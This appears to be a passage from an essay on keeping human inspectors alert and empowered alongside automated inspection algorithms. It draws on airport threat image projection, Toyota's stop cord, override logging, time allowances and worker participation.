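Airport screeners also search for things that rarely appear. To keep them alert, many airports use threat image projection, which adds artificial images of prohibited items to X-rays of real bags during normal work. Hofer and Schwaninger describe the feedback in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. Screeners see one message when they detect an artificial threat and another when they fail to detect one in time. If they raise an alarm on an image with no artificial threat,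 a third message tells them so, which means that the suspicion concerns the real bag.

The idea predates its use at airports. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

The system records how many of the planted threats each screener finds. Many European airports give additional training to screeners who fall below a minimum, and let them return only after they pass a test. The scores are imprecise unless they are based on a lot of data. If a screener finds 20 of 25 planted threats, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 61% to 91%. With 80 out of 100, it narrows to between 71% and 87%. Hofer and Schwaninger therefore recommend aggregating the data before using it to assess individuals.

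A good score on planted threats doesn't prove that the method helps screeners find real ones. The evidence that it helps is mostly indirect: people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, and planted threats provide feedback that screeners would rarely get otherwise. But in several experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback made people more reluctant to report rare targets, so planting only a few threats could lead screeners to miss more real ones.

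A factory that inspects camera images could copy the method fairly directly. It would need a library of real defects and software that could add them to images of sound parts with matching light and angles. It would also need a record of the altered images, so that nobody scraps a sound part or trains the algorithm on an artificial defect. Where inspectors handle the parts themselves, the plant would have to use real defective parts with hidden marks and count them back in, so that none reaches a customer.

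The planted defects also have to look as though the algorithm has passed them. If they are all flagged, an inspector can find every one by agreeing with the algorithm. On a screening line, the factory would therefore have to send some passed parts to the inspector.

Suppose an inspector on the invented line checks every part the algorithm passed, and the plant adds five planted defects for every thousand parts made. The share of defective parts would rise from about one in 680 to one in 150. Inspecting the five added parts would take less than half a minute, so most of the extra work would be preparing them. At a thousand parts a day, the plant would need 20 working days to collect 100 results for one inspector. It would also have to count false rejects, since an inspector who rejected everything would find every planted defect.

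This method helps inspectors stay attentive and get feedback, and it measures how well they catch defects the algorithm misses. It can't prepare them for a kind of defect that no one at the plant has seen.

### Holding parts and stopping the line

Inspectors who can still recognise a bad part also need the right to act on what they see. The best-known example of this right is at Toyota, where a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord and a team leader comes to help. If they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station, the line stops.

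The evidence on Toyota's stop cord is mostly descriptive. Toyota also trains its team leaders and works to remove the causes of problems, so a description of its plants can't show how much of their quality comes from the cord. It also shows little about inspectors who disagree with an algorithm, but it does show that a large manufacturer can let ordinary workers interrupt production and remain competitive.

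GE Appliances reports that stopping a line costs $300 to $500 a minute, so a two-minute stop costs $600 to $1,000. For most doubtful parts, the right to hold the part would be enough. The inspector puts it on a rack without asking anyone's permission, the line keeps moving, and a named person re-examines the part by a set time. If inspectors hold one part in 200 and each re-examination takes three minutes, this adds 15 minutes of work per thousand parts.

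A plant can check whether inspectors use their right to hold parts by counting the held parts. If nobody has held one for months, but a second inspection of accepted parts keeps finding defects, the inspectors either aren't seeing the defects or don't feel free to act on them. Inspectors who miss defects need practice, while those who don't feel free to act need supervisors to react differently when they hold a part.

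Asking inspectors whether they feel in control is a less reliable check. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), 60 people used a joystick to follow a moving target. They were not told that a computer was correcting their errors to varying degrees. They felt more in control when the computer removed a third of the error than when they had no help, and the feeling began to weaken only when it removed more than 90%. Inspectors whose results improve because of an algorithm might overestimate their own influence in the same way, though steering a cursor is very different from judging a part.

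### Learning from overrides

Engineers can use a record of overrides to find where an algorithm fails. Oppermann and colleagues suggest marking users' corrections on a timeline alongside other events. A plant might then notice that its inspectors started rejecting more parts that the algorithm had passed on the day the plant changed a lamp. The timeline is still a design idea, but Alibaba's packing experiment showed that studying how people deviate from an algorithm's instructions can improve those instructions.

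The record is useful only if inspectors continue to override the algorithm when they think it is wrong. Fear of being judged can change how they work. Bertović describes a study in which experienced NDT inspectors spent hours on an area they would normally inspect much faster, because they feared what their superiors would think. Once the researchers promised them anonymity, they worked much as usual. Almog's freelancers also changed their behaviour when they were observed.

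Feedback itself can still help. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, effort fell less when people expected feedback on their own monitoring. A plant could therefore show inspectors their own results and give engineers the same records without names. In a team of three inspectors, engineers could easily guess whose records they were reading, so the plant would also need a rule against using the records in appraisals.

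Managers may need to know whether an inspector is clearing every flag without looking. They can find out by having someone re-examine a sample of each inspector's decisions, including those that agreed with the algorithm. This tests the quality of the decisions without treating disagreement as misconduct.

Choosing a reason from a short list might take ten seconds. On the invented line, an inspector who released all 29 false rejects in a batch of a thousand would spend about five minutes choosing reasons. Confirming a flag should take as many clicks as releasing a part, so that agreeing with the algorithm is no quicker than overruling it.

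### Enough time to look

These rights are little use to an inspector who has no time to check. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, checking the 48 parts flagged per thousand on the invented line takes 24 minutes. If a new material doubles the number of false rejects, the flagged parts rise to about 77 and checking them takes 39 minutes. A plant should therefore base the time allowance on the number of flags, because an allowance based on output would give inspectors the least time per flag when the algorithm was performing worst.

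Under a European rule quoted by CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, airport screeners should also normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then stop for at least ten. At a checkpoint, they move to another position during those ten minutes, so the airport doesn't lose their labour. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time, so 20 minutes is not a proven limit for factories to copy.

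Rotation could still be worthwhile because an inspector who alternates between reviewing flags and measuring or reworking parts stays familiar with more of the job. If the inspector had no other work to do, the same breaks from reviewing would take up a third of their time.

### Giving inspectors a say

Inspectors who help design these arrangements could notice problems that managers and engineers overlook. LEGO's quality workers, for example, tried augmented-reality glasses and chose a display instead. Bertović recommends involving inspectors in decisions after an inspection too, because research on social loafing suggests that people work harder when they have more responsibility.

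The broadest set of proposals for such work comes from Oppermann and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology, who derived ten principles from their industry workshops and interviews and from earlier research. People should engage actively with the AI, understand its decisions and have clear roles. The AI should reduce physical strain, give help that fits the situation, reveal patterns behind defects and help workers understand its strengths and limits. Training should adapt to each user's expertise. Plants should document what they learn and capture knowledge that is hard to put into words.

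Oppermann and colleagues call the principles an initial sample, not a definitive framework, and have yet to test whether following them preserves skill. Some of the principles could conflict in practice. The researchers want AI to take over repetitive tasks, but inspectors keep their ability to search by doing a repetitive task, searching one part after another. Recording what experienced inspectors know protects the plant when they leave, but could also make them easier to replace.

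Inspectors are well placed to judge such conflicts because they know which repetitive tasks hurt their backs or eyes and which teach them something about the parts. A two-hour workshop for 20 inspectors would take 40 working hours, the same as one month of the practice programme.
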